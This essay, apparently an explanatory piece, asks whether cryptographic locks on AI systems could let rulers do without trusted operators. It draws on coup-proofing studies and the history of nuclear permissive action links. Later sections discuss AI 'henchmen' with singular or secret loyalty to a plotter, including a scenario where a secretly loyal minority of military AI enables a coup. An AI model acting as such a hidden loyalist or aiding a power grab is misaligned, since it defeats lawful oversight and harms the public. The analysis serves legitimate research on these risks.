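# Whether cryptographic control of AI systems lets rulers dispense with trusted operators

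## Why rulers depend on operators, and the argument that locks on AI could end it

Cryptographic control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means building the system so that it works only for someone who holds a secret number, the key. Some nuclear weapons already have a similar control, a coded lock called a permissive action link, which keeps the crew from arming the weapon without the right code. If machines run by AI could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, and worked only for the holder of a key, a ruler with the key might no longer need people whose loyalty he had to win and keep. A ruler here means any person or small group that commands a state, lawfully or not.

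### The need for people

Rulers depend on operators, meaning everyone whose work is needed to carry out an order, such as the pilot, the prison guard and the clerk who draws up the list of names. Operators can refuse an order, and they can also use what they control for their own purposes. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize a state, starts from the observation that even dictators rely on others. Armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, and this dependence spreads power through a society whether or not its constitution does.

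*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two restraints on any government. First, if a government antagonises its security apparatus (the army, the police and the intelligence services) too much, or does too much harm to the part of the population that supplies the recruits, the apparatus can overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Second, the people in the apparatus can refuse particular orders, either as an organisation or individually.

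Fear of overthrow restrains a ruler in advance, but carrying out the threat requires a number of people to act together at some risk to their lives. People can refuse orders without conspiring, and sometimes their absence is enough. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, a study of how Middle Eastern regimes protect themselves from their own armies, points out that a regime can survive a passive army, since only the army's active opposition threatens it, but may fall if its security services stop doing their job. He cites Trotsky, who noted the desertion of the police in St Petersburg in 1917.

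Money reduces rulers' dependence on ordinary citizens more than their dependence on soldiers. A state that lives on oil revenue needs less tax from its people, and so less of their consent. But as Kulveit and colleagues note, such a state also uses its wealth to keep elites and the military loyal.

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) give the standard definition of a coup, which is an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. They left out 52 self-coups, in which a leader already in office seized powers that the law did not give him. Self-coups matter as much as other coups for the question of AI, because a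 president who wants to rule without a parliament also has to find people willing to shut it down.

Coup plotters depend on operators too. According to Powell and Thyne, the Senegalese prime minister Mamadou Dia's 1962 attempt failed because he could not gain support throughout the military. But a small number of active participants can be enough if most of the army stays out of it. Forethought observes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

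### Coup-proofing and what it costs

Quinlivan defines coup-proofing as the actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup. He found the same five elements in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. The rulers gave the posts that matter most in a coup to people tied to them by family, tribe or religion. They built a second army alongside the regular one and set up several security agencies that watched the soldiers and each other. They also trained regular officers well in the technical side of their work, and they funded all of this.

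Rulers who rely on loyal people seldom have enough of them, and the loyal are not always the ablest. Quinlivan calculates the limits for Syria, where President Hafez al-Asad and most of the men around him were Alawites, a religious minority making up about 12 per cent of the population. Men aged 20 to 39 make up 11.4 per cent of the population, so if every Alawite man of that age joined the security forces, there would be 13.7 of them per thousand Syrians. The United States has slightly more than two police officers per thousand people, but security forces that must impose order may need as many as 20, as in Ulster. Adding every Alawite man up to the age of 49 raises the Syrian figure only to 18.4. A field army is even harder to staff. To fill the lower ranks of one division, about 10,000 men, a community must number more than 70,000, even if every man of the right age serves.

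Saddam Hussein's regime in Iraq tried putting loyalty first in some of its forces, then competence. The Popular Army, the ruling party's militia, grew to perhaps 650,000 men during the war with Iran in the 1980s, but it was poorly trained and short of supporting weapons, and it frequently collapsed when the Iranians attacked. The Republican Guard began that war as little more than a brigade, which Saddam had filled with party members and increasingly with men from his home town of Tikrit. When defeat began to look possible, the regime expanded the Guard to 28 brigades. Tikrit could not supply enough men, so the regime moved in competent officers from the regular army and drafted college students. The Guard became the force that Iraq relied on for its later offensives. After the Gulf War of 1991, the regime formed the Special Republican Guard to protect its core from other forces, including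 the ordinary Republican Guard.

Protecting a ruler against coups also weakens the armed forces in smaller ways. The Saudi air force commonly restricted fuel for training flights, which kept its pilots within a short range. Syria sent its new T-72 tanks first to the units around Damascus and passed the older T-62s to the troops facing the enemy. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, applies the same reasoning to foreign policy. He expects leaders who strengthen their protections against coups to lose both the incentive and the ability to start a conflict abroad to divert attention from trouble at home.

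Quinlivan argues that well-trained regular officers are less likely to attempt a coup, because they understand how much force it would take to beat the second army. They would want more units, which means more conspirators and more messages, any of which could expose the plot. The trade-off between loyalty and competence is therefore probably sharpest in the units nearest the ruler, which face no such obstacle. In early 1984, while President Asad was ill, his brother Rifaat commanded the largest force in Damascus, four brigades raised to protect the regime. Asad had to bring in other guard units against him, and the standoff lasted weeks, until the brothers met face to face.

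### Whether rival forces prevent coups

Counterbalancing, or setting armed forces to watch each other, is the part of coup-proofing that researchers have measured best. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) combined yearly data on the security forces of many countries with sixteen case studies. She found that counterbalancing makes a coup attempt less likely to succeed but is not associated with fewer attempts, and that creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. De Bruin (2021) describes the full dataset, which covers 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 and records how each force is commanded, staffed, equipped and deployed.

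Her explanation is that members of the rival force have reason to fear that a new government would disband them, so some of them fight. In her later book, De Bruin looked closely at sixteen attempts, twelve of which failed. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, this threat of resistance mattered much more than any difficulty the plotters had in coordinating across several forces. New popular militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the next year, while new presidential guards and militarised police showed no statistically significant effect. An armed counterweight also made coup attempts more likely to grow into civil wars.

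De Bruin concedes that the link between new forces and coup attempts may run the other way, since a ruler who already expects a coup has the most reason to create a new guard. This weakens the finding that new forces provoke coup attempts, but it doesn't show that counterbalancing deters them, and other work also casts doubt on deterrence. Gutmann, a coup researcher at the University of Hamburg, writes that his own results left him unimpressed with counterbalancing's ability to prevent coups. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated coup-proofing keeps rulers in office longer while the general risk of a coup stays high. All these methods change who could overthrow a ruler without removing everyone who could.

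### Why AI looks like a way out

An AI workforce would seem to end rulers' dependence on operators. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems successfully controlled by their owners do not form independent power bases, take part in corruption or challenge authority out of personal conviction. Forethought describes systems with singular loyalty, which are openly designed to obey one person or a small group, and thinks that a coup leader could use them after the coup to replace even the people who had helped him.

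On this view, a ruler with one capable and obedient system can run many copies of it, so he no longer faces the Syrian choice between the able officer and the cousin. This assumes a great deal of technical progress. Forethought has in mind AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, together with robots that can fully replace human soldiers. In April 2025 it described these capabilities as far beyond those of existing systems.

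But a machine that obeys whoever gives it orders would also obey a mutinous colonel. The ruler therefore needs a way to make sure that the machine works only for him, and according to the argument, cryptography could provide one.

### Weights, keys and trusted people

Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, which determine how the model responds to its input. Anyone who has this file and suitable computers can run the model, so controlling the model requires controlling either the file or the means of using it.

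Encryption scrambles a file so that it is useless without the key. Guessing the key to a modern cipher is hopeless, because a key of 256 binary digits has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, a number with 78 digits. If the weights are decrypted only inside machines that have received the key, a thief who copies the stored file cannot use them.

A digital signature instead shows who issued an order. The signer has two mathematically related keys. He uses the private key, which he keeps secret, to compute a signature from the text of the order, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the order. If someone changes a word of the order, the check fails. A machine that holds only the public key can therefore recognise the ruler's orders, and someone who takes it apart will not find the private key needed to forge one.

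Unlocking a system is easily confused with authorising its use. An unlock code, such as the key to encrypted weights, makes a system work, while an authorisation, such as a signed order, permits a particular use of it. A technician might have the code without an order, and a general might have a valid order for a system that nobody can start.

A key holder is a person who can issue, or help issue, the authorisation that a system requires. With a threshold key, the designer divides a key among *n* people so that any *k* of them, but no fewer, can use it. In a three-of-five scheme, two holders cannot use the key without a third. The ruler may also want proof that a distant computer is running the software he approved before he sends it a key. Attested hardware provides this proof with a chip that uses its own key to sign a report of the software it has loaded.

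An AI system and its lock need maintainers, meaning anyone who designs, builds, trains, updates, hosts or repairs either one.

Security engineers call a person "trusted" if his misconduct could defeat a control, whether or not he is reliable. The locksmith who fitted a bank's vault door is trusted in this sense even if he is a crook, while an honest teller with no way into the vault is untrusted with respect to it. To do without trusted people, a ruler therefore has to change the system until nobody is in a position to defeat it. Replacing them with more reliable people would not be enough, because the replacements could defeat it too.

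### The argument

The case for thinking that locks on AI could do this rests on five premises:

1. An authorised system carries out the order without anyone who could refuse.
2. Without authorisation nobody can use the system, or a copy of it, to any effect that matters.
3. The ruler can give or check the authorisations himself.
4. Nobody who builds or maintains the system or its lock can turn it to other ends or disable it.
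5. Nobody can take the authority from him by taking the keys.

Therefore the ruler needs no trusted operators.

Each premise rules out a way someone could defeat the ruler's control. The first covers soldiers who refuse to fire and guards who stand aside during someone else's coup. The second covers mutineers who seize the machines and thieves who copy the weights. Without the third, the ruler would have to let deputies authorise orders for him, and they could then authorise their own. The fourth covers the engineers, and the fifth covers anyone who might capture the keys, or capture the ruler and force him to use them. If there are no other ways to defeat his control, and every premise holds, the conclusion follows from the definition of "trusted".

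The conclusion has two versions. The strong version is that the ruler needs no trusted people at all, which requires all five premises to hold without exception. Even if the ruler no longer needs ten thousand soldiers, the strong version is false if one engineer can still switch off the lock, because that engineer is a trusted operator.

The weak claim is that the ruler needs fewer trusted people, and different ones. It requires the first premise to hold across enough of the state's work that the machines replace more trusted people than they require. Much of the second premise must also hold, because if stolen copies worked as well as the original, the ruler would have to trust everyone with access to the file. The other three premises can fail in places. Each failure adds people the ruler must trust, such as a deputy who signs orders, a repair crew or the men who guard the keys, but the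 weak claim holds as long as the total is smaller than before.

Reducing the number of people a ruler must trust could make a large difference. By Quinlivan's figures, Saddam's own tribe made up about 0.1 per cent of Iraq's population, far too few to staff an army but perhaps enough to guard the keys to AI systems. But having fewer trusted people can give each of them more power. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, then the Iraqi regime's only security chief, nearly succeeded in a coup despite poor organisation and little political support. The regime responded by creating more security agencies.

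## What locks on nuclear weapons did, and who still had to be trusted

In the 1960s, the United States began putting coded locks, called permissive action links (PALs), on its nuclear weapons. They are the best-documented attempt to protect a powerful machine from the people who handle it. The locks let the government leave bombs with soldiers and allies who could guard them, move them and load them onto aircraft, but could not arm them without the code.

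### Bombs on allied aircraft

In the 1950s the United States feared that Soviet tanks would overrun Western Europe, and it could not keep enough troops there to stop them. It relied on nuclear weapons instead and placed some with its NATO allies, according to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* by Steven Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has pieced together what the public record says about the locks on these weapons. Under American law only the president could authorise the weapons' use, so American soldiers stayed with them as custodians, or operators with physical possession of a weapon or machine.

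In 1960 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, found that this custody was weak. According to *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013), a collection of studies of governments that came close to losing control of their arsenals, the only protection against theft or unauthorised use was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine, guarding an aircraft that had live nuclear weapons on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. When the visitors asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off, he said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist in the party, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

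OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a reprint of a guide to the declassified documents, records that the committee asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the weapons on allied fighter-bombers. In August 1961, as the Berlin crisis worsened, President Kennedy asked for urgent measures to strengthen control over the weapons in NATO.

By then the weapons laboratories had a device to offer, a small coded receiver to be placed in a part of the weapon that was hard to reach. A memorandum proposed it in January 1961, and in the spring the Sandia laboratory showed Congress a prototype. The device was first called a "prohibited action link", a name the military disliked.

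Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the choices in a memorandum of 29 May 1962, which accompanies the president's order in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He listed four things a lock might be for, each technically harder than the one before:

1. to stop a single psychotic individual;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
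3. to keep American or allied forces from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle;
4. to make the weapons useless to a group or foreign power that seized them.

Wiesner thought that existing precautions met the first aim, at least in part. Nobody could fully achieve the last aim until the laboratories had developed a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. He estimated the cost of five programmes. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft on alert. The largest covered every American nuclear weapon dispersed to NATO, including those of American units and of aircraft carriers in European waters. It would cost about $23 million and had a target date of August 1964. On 6 June Kennedy chose the largest in National Security Action Memorandum 160.

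The Cuban missile crisis came four months later, before the locks had reached the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without the president's explicit permission. So the president's control still depended on the commander's willingness to carry out that order.

The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (March 1963) put the programme among the government's most urgent, but the work still took much longer than Wiesner had planned. When two NATO members, apparently Greece and Turkey, quarrelled in 1974, the defence secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons in the region had no PALs and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of those weapons. As late as 1981, about half the locks on American weapons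 in Europe were mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap.

### Whom the first locks were meant to stop

Many people believe that the government invented the PAL to stop a mad American general from starting a war, as in the film *Dr Strangelove*. The government did have some reason to worry about this. General Thomas Power headed Strategic Air Command, the force of long-range bombers and missiles, in the early 1960s. One of his subordinates thought he was unstable and feared that he could launch the force himself.

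But Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, argues that this was not the main purpose, and that Kennedy could never have sold the idea to Congress on those grounds. The first concern was American weapons physically held by allies. Less than twenty years after the war, the Soviet Union dreaded German access to nuclear weapons. Congress thought France unstable, since rebel generals had seized Algiers in 1961 while a French nuclear device was in the Sahara awaiting a test. The second concern was capture. American plans for defending West Germany required nuclear shells and mines close to the border, where the first Soviet attack might overrun them. The military had opposed PALs, partly because it resented the suggestion that it could not be trusted and partly because it feared a lock might fail. It accepted them when it saw that it could keep locked weapons near the front without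 giving the enemy working bombs.

Bellovin also says that the threat had nothing to do with American launch officers. That is right about missile crews in the United States, whom Kennedy's order did not cover. It is less true of American troops in Europe, because Wiesner's third aim names "our own" forces alongside allied ones and the order applied to both. Bellovin himself mentions the danger that a junior officer might fire a weapon out of desperation. Even so, the PAL was mainly meant to stop foreigners and anyone who seized a weapon, and frightened junior officers were a lesser concern. A ruler who fears a coup worries most about his own senior officers, whom the PAL's designers hardly considered.

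### What the lock does

A PAL is a coded switch deep inside the weapon, where nobody can reach it without taking the weapon apart. In 1961 the Livermore laboratory began working on a weapon that would become unusable if anyone interfered with the lock, rather than on an indestructible lock, and by 1964 it had shown that this was possible. In later types, too many wrong codes or an attempt at tampering will disable the weapon until the factory rebuilds it.

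The public record describes these types:

| Type | Length of code | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 3 digits, later more | Two people could each hold half of a longer code |
| Category A | 4 digits | An electromechanical switch, for missiles |
| Category B | 4 digits | Control from the cockpit, for bombs; crews could check or change the code |
| Category C | 6 digits | A limit on wrong guesses, which some late category B locks also had |
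| Category D | 6 digits | Several codes, for training, for disabling the weapon or for unlocking different groups of weapons |
| Category F | 12 digits | A longer code and more electronics |

These codes are very short compared with the 256-bit keys of modern ciphers. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values and a six-digit code has a million, and a computer could try them all almost instantly if nothing stopped it. The codes are safe only because the weapon counts guesses and can disable itself after too many. If it allowed ten attempts, a thief guessing at random would have one chance in 100,000 of finding a six-digit code and one in 100 billion of finding a twelve-digit one.

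The internal workings of a permissive action link (PAL) are secret. After years of library work and requests for official documents, Bellovin wrote that he still knew nothing definite about them. He judged that people could have bypassed the early types, with difficulty, but that bypassing category F appears impossible. Nobody outside the weapons programmes can check that, so the PAL's reputation for strength depends largely on what the institutions that built it say.

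### Unlocking a weapon and ordering its use

A PAL is a lock that is part of the bomb. People often confuse it with a coded switch, or use control system, which is part of the missile or aircraft and prevents the launch or release of the weapon. When B-1 bombers stood on alert, crews unlocked the PALs in their bombs before take-off but could not release the bombs until they received a further code.

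American officers were a main concern behind these switches. In August 1963, officials put off deciding on a lock for the Minuteman, the long-range missile based in silos in the United States, until they had a feasibility report (Department of Defense, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). By the early 1970s the government had recognised the danger from insiders, and by about 1977 it had installed coded switches on strategic missiles and bombers. Bellovin writes in *When your security is too secure* (2025) that the missile switches were there to control the officers who would carry out the launch.

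PAL codes and switch codes are not orders to attack. An American president carries a card with codes that identify him. If he decided on an attack, he would read part of the card to an officer at the Pentagon's command centre, who would check it and pass the order on. The military keeps the PAL codes elsewhere. Bellovin reports that air force bases hold them in encrypted form, and he suggests that the message authorising an attack could carry the key to decrypt them.

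Officials have repeatedly lost track of the president's own codes. President Carter's went to the dry cleaner's in a suit, and the FBI took President Reagan's away with his clothes after a gunman shot him in 1981. According to Sokolski and Tertrais, President Clinton mislaid his card around 2000, and nobody noticed for several months, until it was time for new codes. None of these losses unlocked a weapon, because the card only identifies the president. But a president without his codes might be unable to give an order that anyone would accept.

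Officers need some proof that an order is genuine, and governments have sometimes relied on weak proof. According to Sokolski and Tertrais, General de Gaulle assumed that French commanders would recognise his voice. A digital signature would be far harder to imitate, but slow to send to a submarine. Bellovin notes that the radio signals that reach deeply submerged submarines carry about one bit a minute. At that speed, a 512-bit signature, a common size today, would take about eight and a half hours to arrive.

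### Always and never

Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies nuclear command, used the term "always/never dilemma" for the difficulty of ensuring that a nuclear weapon always works when a valid order comes and never works without one. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* adds a third demand, for far more civilian control than governments ask for with ordinary weapons, and observes that measures to secure this control can make the first two demands harder to reconcile. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Scott Sagan concludes that political leaders have asked the military commands to do the impossible.

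A lock helps prevent unauthorized use of a weapon, but it also makes the weapon less certain to work when ordered. If the code does not arrive, the weapon is as useless as if the enemy had destroyed it. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber operations and nuclear weapons* points out that an enemy is also more likely to destroy or disable weapons covered with safeguards before anyone can use them. A government can make the code more likely to arrive by giving it to more people, but each of them could misuse it.

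Giving the code to more people lowers the risk that nobody can unlock the weapon but raises the risk that somebody misuses the code, and both effects can be large. Suppose that *n* people each hold the whole code, and that each has a probability *p* of being dead or out of reach when the order comes and a probability *q* of misusing the code. If these events are independent, the chance that nobody can unlock the weapon is *pⁿ*, and the chance that somebody misuses the code is 1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. Let *p* be one half and *q* one in a thousand. With one holder, there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody can unlock the weapon and a 0.1 per cent chance of misuse. With ten holders, the first falls to about 0.1 per cent and the second rises to about 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a real attack on a capital would probably kill many of the holders together, which is a reason to spread the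 code even more widely.

Governments have usually leaned towards "always". Tertrais writes in the introduction to his book with Sokolski that the American air defence command could fire nuclear weapons in combat without the president's specific approval, and that Strategic Air Command could retaliate if an enemy nuclear attack was under way and nobody could reach him. Submarines are hard to contact and unlikely to be captured, so the American navy went without coded controls on its missiles until the 1990s. Until then a submarine's commander was technically able to launch without any signal from outside, and Tertrais notes that British commanders still could in 2013. Arceneaux, who studies nuclear command systems, warns that states endanger stability when, early in a crisis, they give lower commanders the ability to use the weapons.

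Wiesner had seen that the same hardware could serve either requirement. He assured Kennedy that officers at any level could hold the combination. The government could even release it to the American custodian in the field, restoring exactly the earlier readiness and control. How far a PAL shifts authority upwards therefore depends on who is given the combination, and the government can reverse that decision without modifying the weapon.

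### Eight zeros

In 2004 Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the codes for the Minuteman missiles to 00000000 at every launch centre because it worried that the codes might not be available when needed. He said that the crews' checklist included confirming the zeros, and that this went on until 1977. The Air Force later told the House Armed Services Committee that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

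Bellovin objected that Blair had called the switches on the missiles PALs when they were use control systems. People who say that American nuclear bombs had a code of eight zeros are repeating this confusion. But the story itself did not surprise Bellovin, because the Pentagon was very worried that a faulty lock or procedure would stop it from using its weapons, and in his slides from the same year he gives the zeros as fact. In 2025 he added that the motive was also political, because senior generals did not like or trust Kennedy and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them. He also says that real codes came into use after Blair alerted Congress.

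The Air Force's denial might be true even if Blair was right, because a crew could keep its switches at zero for years without ever enabling a missile. But the public evidence for the zeros is mostly Blair's own account. Tertrais says only that Strategic Air Command "reportedly" bypassed the normal coding until 1977, and cites Blair for it. Blair's account is probably correct, since it fits what everyone agrees about the military's priorities, but no published document settles the question.

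If he was right, a president could have believed for years that his missiles were locked when anyone in the launch centre could have unlocked them without breaking anything. The officers who set the codes had cared more that the missiles would always launch when ordered than that they would never launch without authorisation, and the president had no easy way of finding out.

### Who could still defeat the control

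A working PAL with real codes stopped the sentry, the allied pilot, the thief and the lieutenant about to be overrun from setting off a weapon on their own. But the president still had to trust several other groups, in the security engineer's sense.

Senior officers were the first group who still had to be trusted. Bellovin says that the codes for the missile switches restrained the people charged with launching the missiles, but senior officers had access to those codes. The PAL codes for bombs were also fairly widely distributed, although not to the commanders of individual weapons. Officers with delegated authority need both a code and the power to issue an order, which are the only two things the system withholds from everyone else.

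People also have to generate the codes, encrypt them, carry them to the bases and keep the records that match them to weapons. The National Security Agency produces the president's codes. At some air bases, the stored PAL codes are among the first things that staff must destroy in an emergency. Crews periodically change the codes in the weapons. A dishonest crew might install a code that the president's staff did not have, or keep a copy of the new one. Somebody else could check the work to prevent this, but the checker would have to be trusted too.

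A president also has to trust the people who make the lock, because he cannot open a warhead to check that only the right code will work. The laboratories design the switch and the mechanism that ruins the weapon, and the factory rebuilds weapons that have disabled themselves. Pakistan's officials feared that locks from the United States might let Americans disable Pakistan's weapons.

The last group is the people between the president and the launch crews. The officer who checks the president's identity could reject a genuine order or vouch for a false one. Two-person crews then compare the order with codes from a sealed envelope, so a forgery would have to get past them too, but an insider able to produce properly coded messages could deceive them. Under the law that reorganised the Defense Department, orders run from the president to the defence secretary and then to the commanders of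 the forces, unless the president directs otherwise, a loophole that Blair (2020) points out in *Loose Cannons*. The president can leave out the defence secretary, but somebody must still receive the order. Blair also argues that American planning pushes decisions towards attacks programmed in advance, so that in a confrontation the president might be "the steamrolled party". The officers who write those plans can influence his decision without having any codes.

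These people are far fewer than the soldiers and allies who might otherwise have been able to set off a weapon, which supports the weak claim but not the strong one. Pessimists about nuclear command take a similar view. As Feaver summarizes it in his chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais's book, devices are only as good as the procedures around them, and procedures are only as good as the people who carry them out.

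The Soviet Union at first preferred to rely on people. It declined an American offer of PAL technology in 1971, and according to Bellovin its officials favoured "people watching people who watched still other people". The army, the KGB (the secret police) and a political officer shared control of the weapons. This arrangement was much like the rival security agencies that Quinlivan found in Iraq and Syria, and it depended on the watchers not joining forces. Soviet forces had adopted codes by August 1991, when an air base near Khabarovsk went on high alert and bomber crews received envelopes with the codes they needed to arm their weapons.

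### Ukraine's inherited weapons

The break-up of the Soviet Union in December 1991 left nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as well as Russia. The weapons in Ukraine made up the third-largest stockpile in the world. Over the next two years, Ukraine gained possession of much of this stockpile but not the authority to use it. Nikolai Sokov describes these events in Sokolski and Tertrais's book.

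Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had taken over the briefcase through which Soviet leaders could order a launch. He was supposed to consult the leaders of the three other states over a special telephone line, but they could not stop him, even if he fired missiles from their territory. The Ukrainian government wanted a way to block such a launch.

Meanwhile, the officers in Ukraine were choosing sides. In February 1992 about half the officers of a heavy bomber division at Uzin swore allegiance to Ukraine, and the division's commander said he refused an order to move his aircraft to Russia. On 5 April President Kravchuk placed all the strategic forces in Ukraine under his defence ministry's administrative command, and by the end of the month the officers of all the units in those forces had taken the oath. This gave Ukraine the missiles and bombers. Separate units that answered to Moscow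 looked after the warheads, but in May the staff of two storage sites at air bases also changed their allegiance, and the rest had followed by 1993.

Sokov concludes that Ukraine had in effect become a nuclear power that lacked only the arming codes, which stayed in Moscow. The warheads of the air-launched cruise missiles also had no targeting data, because Moscow had ordered it removed before the staff changed sides. All the human safeguards had failed within about a year and a half, without a shot being fired. The Soviet state had selected these officers for their reliability, but once it ceased to exist, they had to decide for themselves whom to be loyal to.

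It is disputed whether the codes would have kept protecting the weapons. In the autumn of 1991 the staff of the new Ukrainian armed forces studied whether Ukraine could take control of the weapons and use them to deter Russia, and reportedly concluded that taking control was possible in principle. Experts in Russia's missile forces agreed, and thought Ukraine could have operational control in nine months. A research institute in Kharkiv that had developed guidance systems for Soviet missiles reportedly worked on the problem, probably until the end of 1992.

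Yet the study advised against trying. The missiles were built to reach the United States and could hit nothing nearer than the Urals, so Moscow was too close to target. To retarget them, Ukraine would have had to take over the whole command system and find data it did not have. It would also have needed an industry to maintain the warheads and eventually replace them. Officers of the missile army in Ukraine told their government much the same, according to Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador. The United States made clear that it would judge Ukraine by whether it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to do so and to give up the weapons.

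The nine-month estimate deserves some caution because it came from the Russian side, whose officers had reason to make the danger sound urgent. It also referred to operational control, which may not be the same as getting past the lock on a warhead. But if it was even roughly right, Ukraine had the weapons for longer than it would have needed to take control of them. The codes could stop a sudden seizure, such as one by a mutinous regiment. Against a state with its own missile engineers and a year or two to spare, they may only have made the weapons slow and expensive to take over. The expense, the unsuitable missiles and American pressure persuaded Ukraine not to try.

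## Whether a lock secures obedience or only prevents unauthorised use

When the bomber commander at Uzin refused to move his aircraft to Russia, Moscow's codes could stop him from arming a bomb but could not make him take off. A lock by itself therefore does nothing to satisfy the argument's first premise, that an authorised system carries out the order without anyone who could refuse.

### What a lock leaves out

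A coded lock ensures that a weapon works *only if* someone has entered the right code, which is the never requirement. To be free of refusal, a ruler needs the weapon to fire *if* he gives a valid order, which is part of the always requirement. Neither requirement follows from the other. For example, a crew that has the right code and a genuine order but does nothing has not broken the never requirement.

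Cryptographic control can prevent unauthorised use of an AI model, but it cannot make the model obey. Decrypting the weights lets the model run, and a signature shows that an order came from the ruler, but the model's response depends on its training. If its developers trained it to refuse to help with a massacre, it will refuse the key holder too. Attested hardware helps a little more, because it can show that nobody has replaced the model the ruler approved with a less obedient one, but it cannot make the approved model more obedient.

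Locks do make it harder for soldiers to fight against their ruler, though soldiers who need his code to use their weapons can still refuse to fight for him. By Quinlivan's reasoning, that may be enough to save a regime from its army, but not if its police and guards refuse to work.

Even a lock's protection against unauthorised use lapses when the ruler most needs his soldiers. They cannot shoot on his orders unless he unlocks their rifles, and they can then turn those rifles on him.

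### Loyalty built into the machine

A ruler can therefore avoid refusal only if the machine itself is disposed to obey. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a law review article about what governments should require of AI, discusses AI agents, which it defines as systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. It calls an agent loyal if it consistently acts for the benefit of its principal, the person it works for, according to his instructions. Some loyal agents would refuse to break the law for him, but those the article calls "AI henchmen" would break it whenever that served his interests.

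A good henchman would still obey most laws most of the time, but only to avoid getting caught, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit so the police won't search his car. The singularly loyal AI systems that worry Forethought are henchmen that serve one person or a small group.

American law makes it a crime for an official to wilfully deprive people of their constitutional rights, and the maximum penalty is death. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an AI henchman would not fear personal punishment, and that prosecutors could not offer it a lighter sentence for testifying against its master.

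In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, argues that a leader who is dismantling the checks on his power has to offer his supporters a plausible ideology and justify each step. This limits how openly he can grab power. If machines carried out his policies, he could stop justifying them to his staff.

Loyal people also grow old, and their successors may have other loyalties. AI systems seem to avoid this problem, because an exact copy of a model has the same dispositions as the original, and a computer can quickly check that two copies match. A ruler with a loyal model could keep copying it for as long as he had computers to run it on. Forethought thinks coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by using AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals.

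This argument is strong when applied to the file but weaker when applied to what its copies will do, because identical copies can act differently if they receive different information. The ruler will also want better models as his enemies acquire theirs, and somebody will have to establish from scratch that each new model will obey him.

Copying also makes failures happen together. Suppose a ruler needs 70 out of 100 soldiers to obey, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that too few obey is less than one in a million. If he instead has 100 copies of one model, and there is a 10 per cent chance that its training makes it refuse this kind of order, there is a 10 per cent chance that all 100 copies refuse.

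The comparison somewhat overstates the machines' disadvantage, since real soldiers watch each other and can also refuse all at once. A ruler could also rehearse the order with a model thousands of times in simulation, which he could hardly do with a regiment. But he would have to find any fault that would make the model refuse during rehearsal, because if he missed it, no obedient minority would be left to carry out the order.

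### How much of the force has to obey

A ruler might not need to automate his whole army. Forethought claims that coups have succeeded with a few battalions, even though the rest of the army should have been able to defeat them. Davidson's explanation on AXRP draws on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book about military coups. Most soldiers want to avoid killing their comrades and to be on the winning side, so each acts on what he expects the others to do.

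The plotters must make everyone expect the coup to succeed. They may seize a radio station and announce that the old government has fallen, or call the senior commanders to a meeting and tell them that everyone in the room has already agreed. Nobody objects, and each commander takes the others' silence for support. A tenth of the army can then defeat the rest, even if the rest prefer the old government, because finding out how many others share that preference is too dangerous.

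Davidson thinks the same could happen with machines. If 10 per cent of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter, and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10 per cent would be enough. Open loyalty would be less useful to a plotter than secret loyalty, because if everybody knows the robots around the palace obey only the president, other commanders can plan for it.

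The example depends more on the 90 per cent than on the 10, and De Bruin's finding that rival forces sometimes fight back gives some reason to doubt it. A lock could help here, because if the ruler controlled the codes for the rest of the army's weapons, those units would have trouble intervening whatever they thought of him. A small obedient force and a large locked one would together be far more useful to him than either alone. Cryptography would still only prevent use, and the obedience would have to come from elsewhere. Cryptography would also work only on weapons that have locks, which most of the world's rifles lack.

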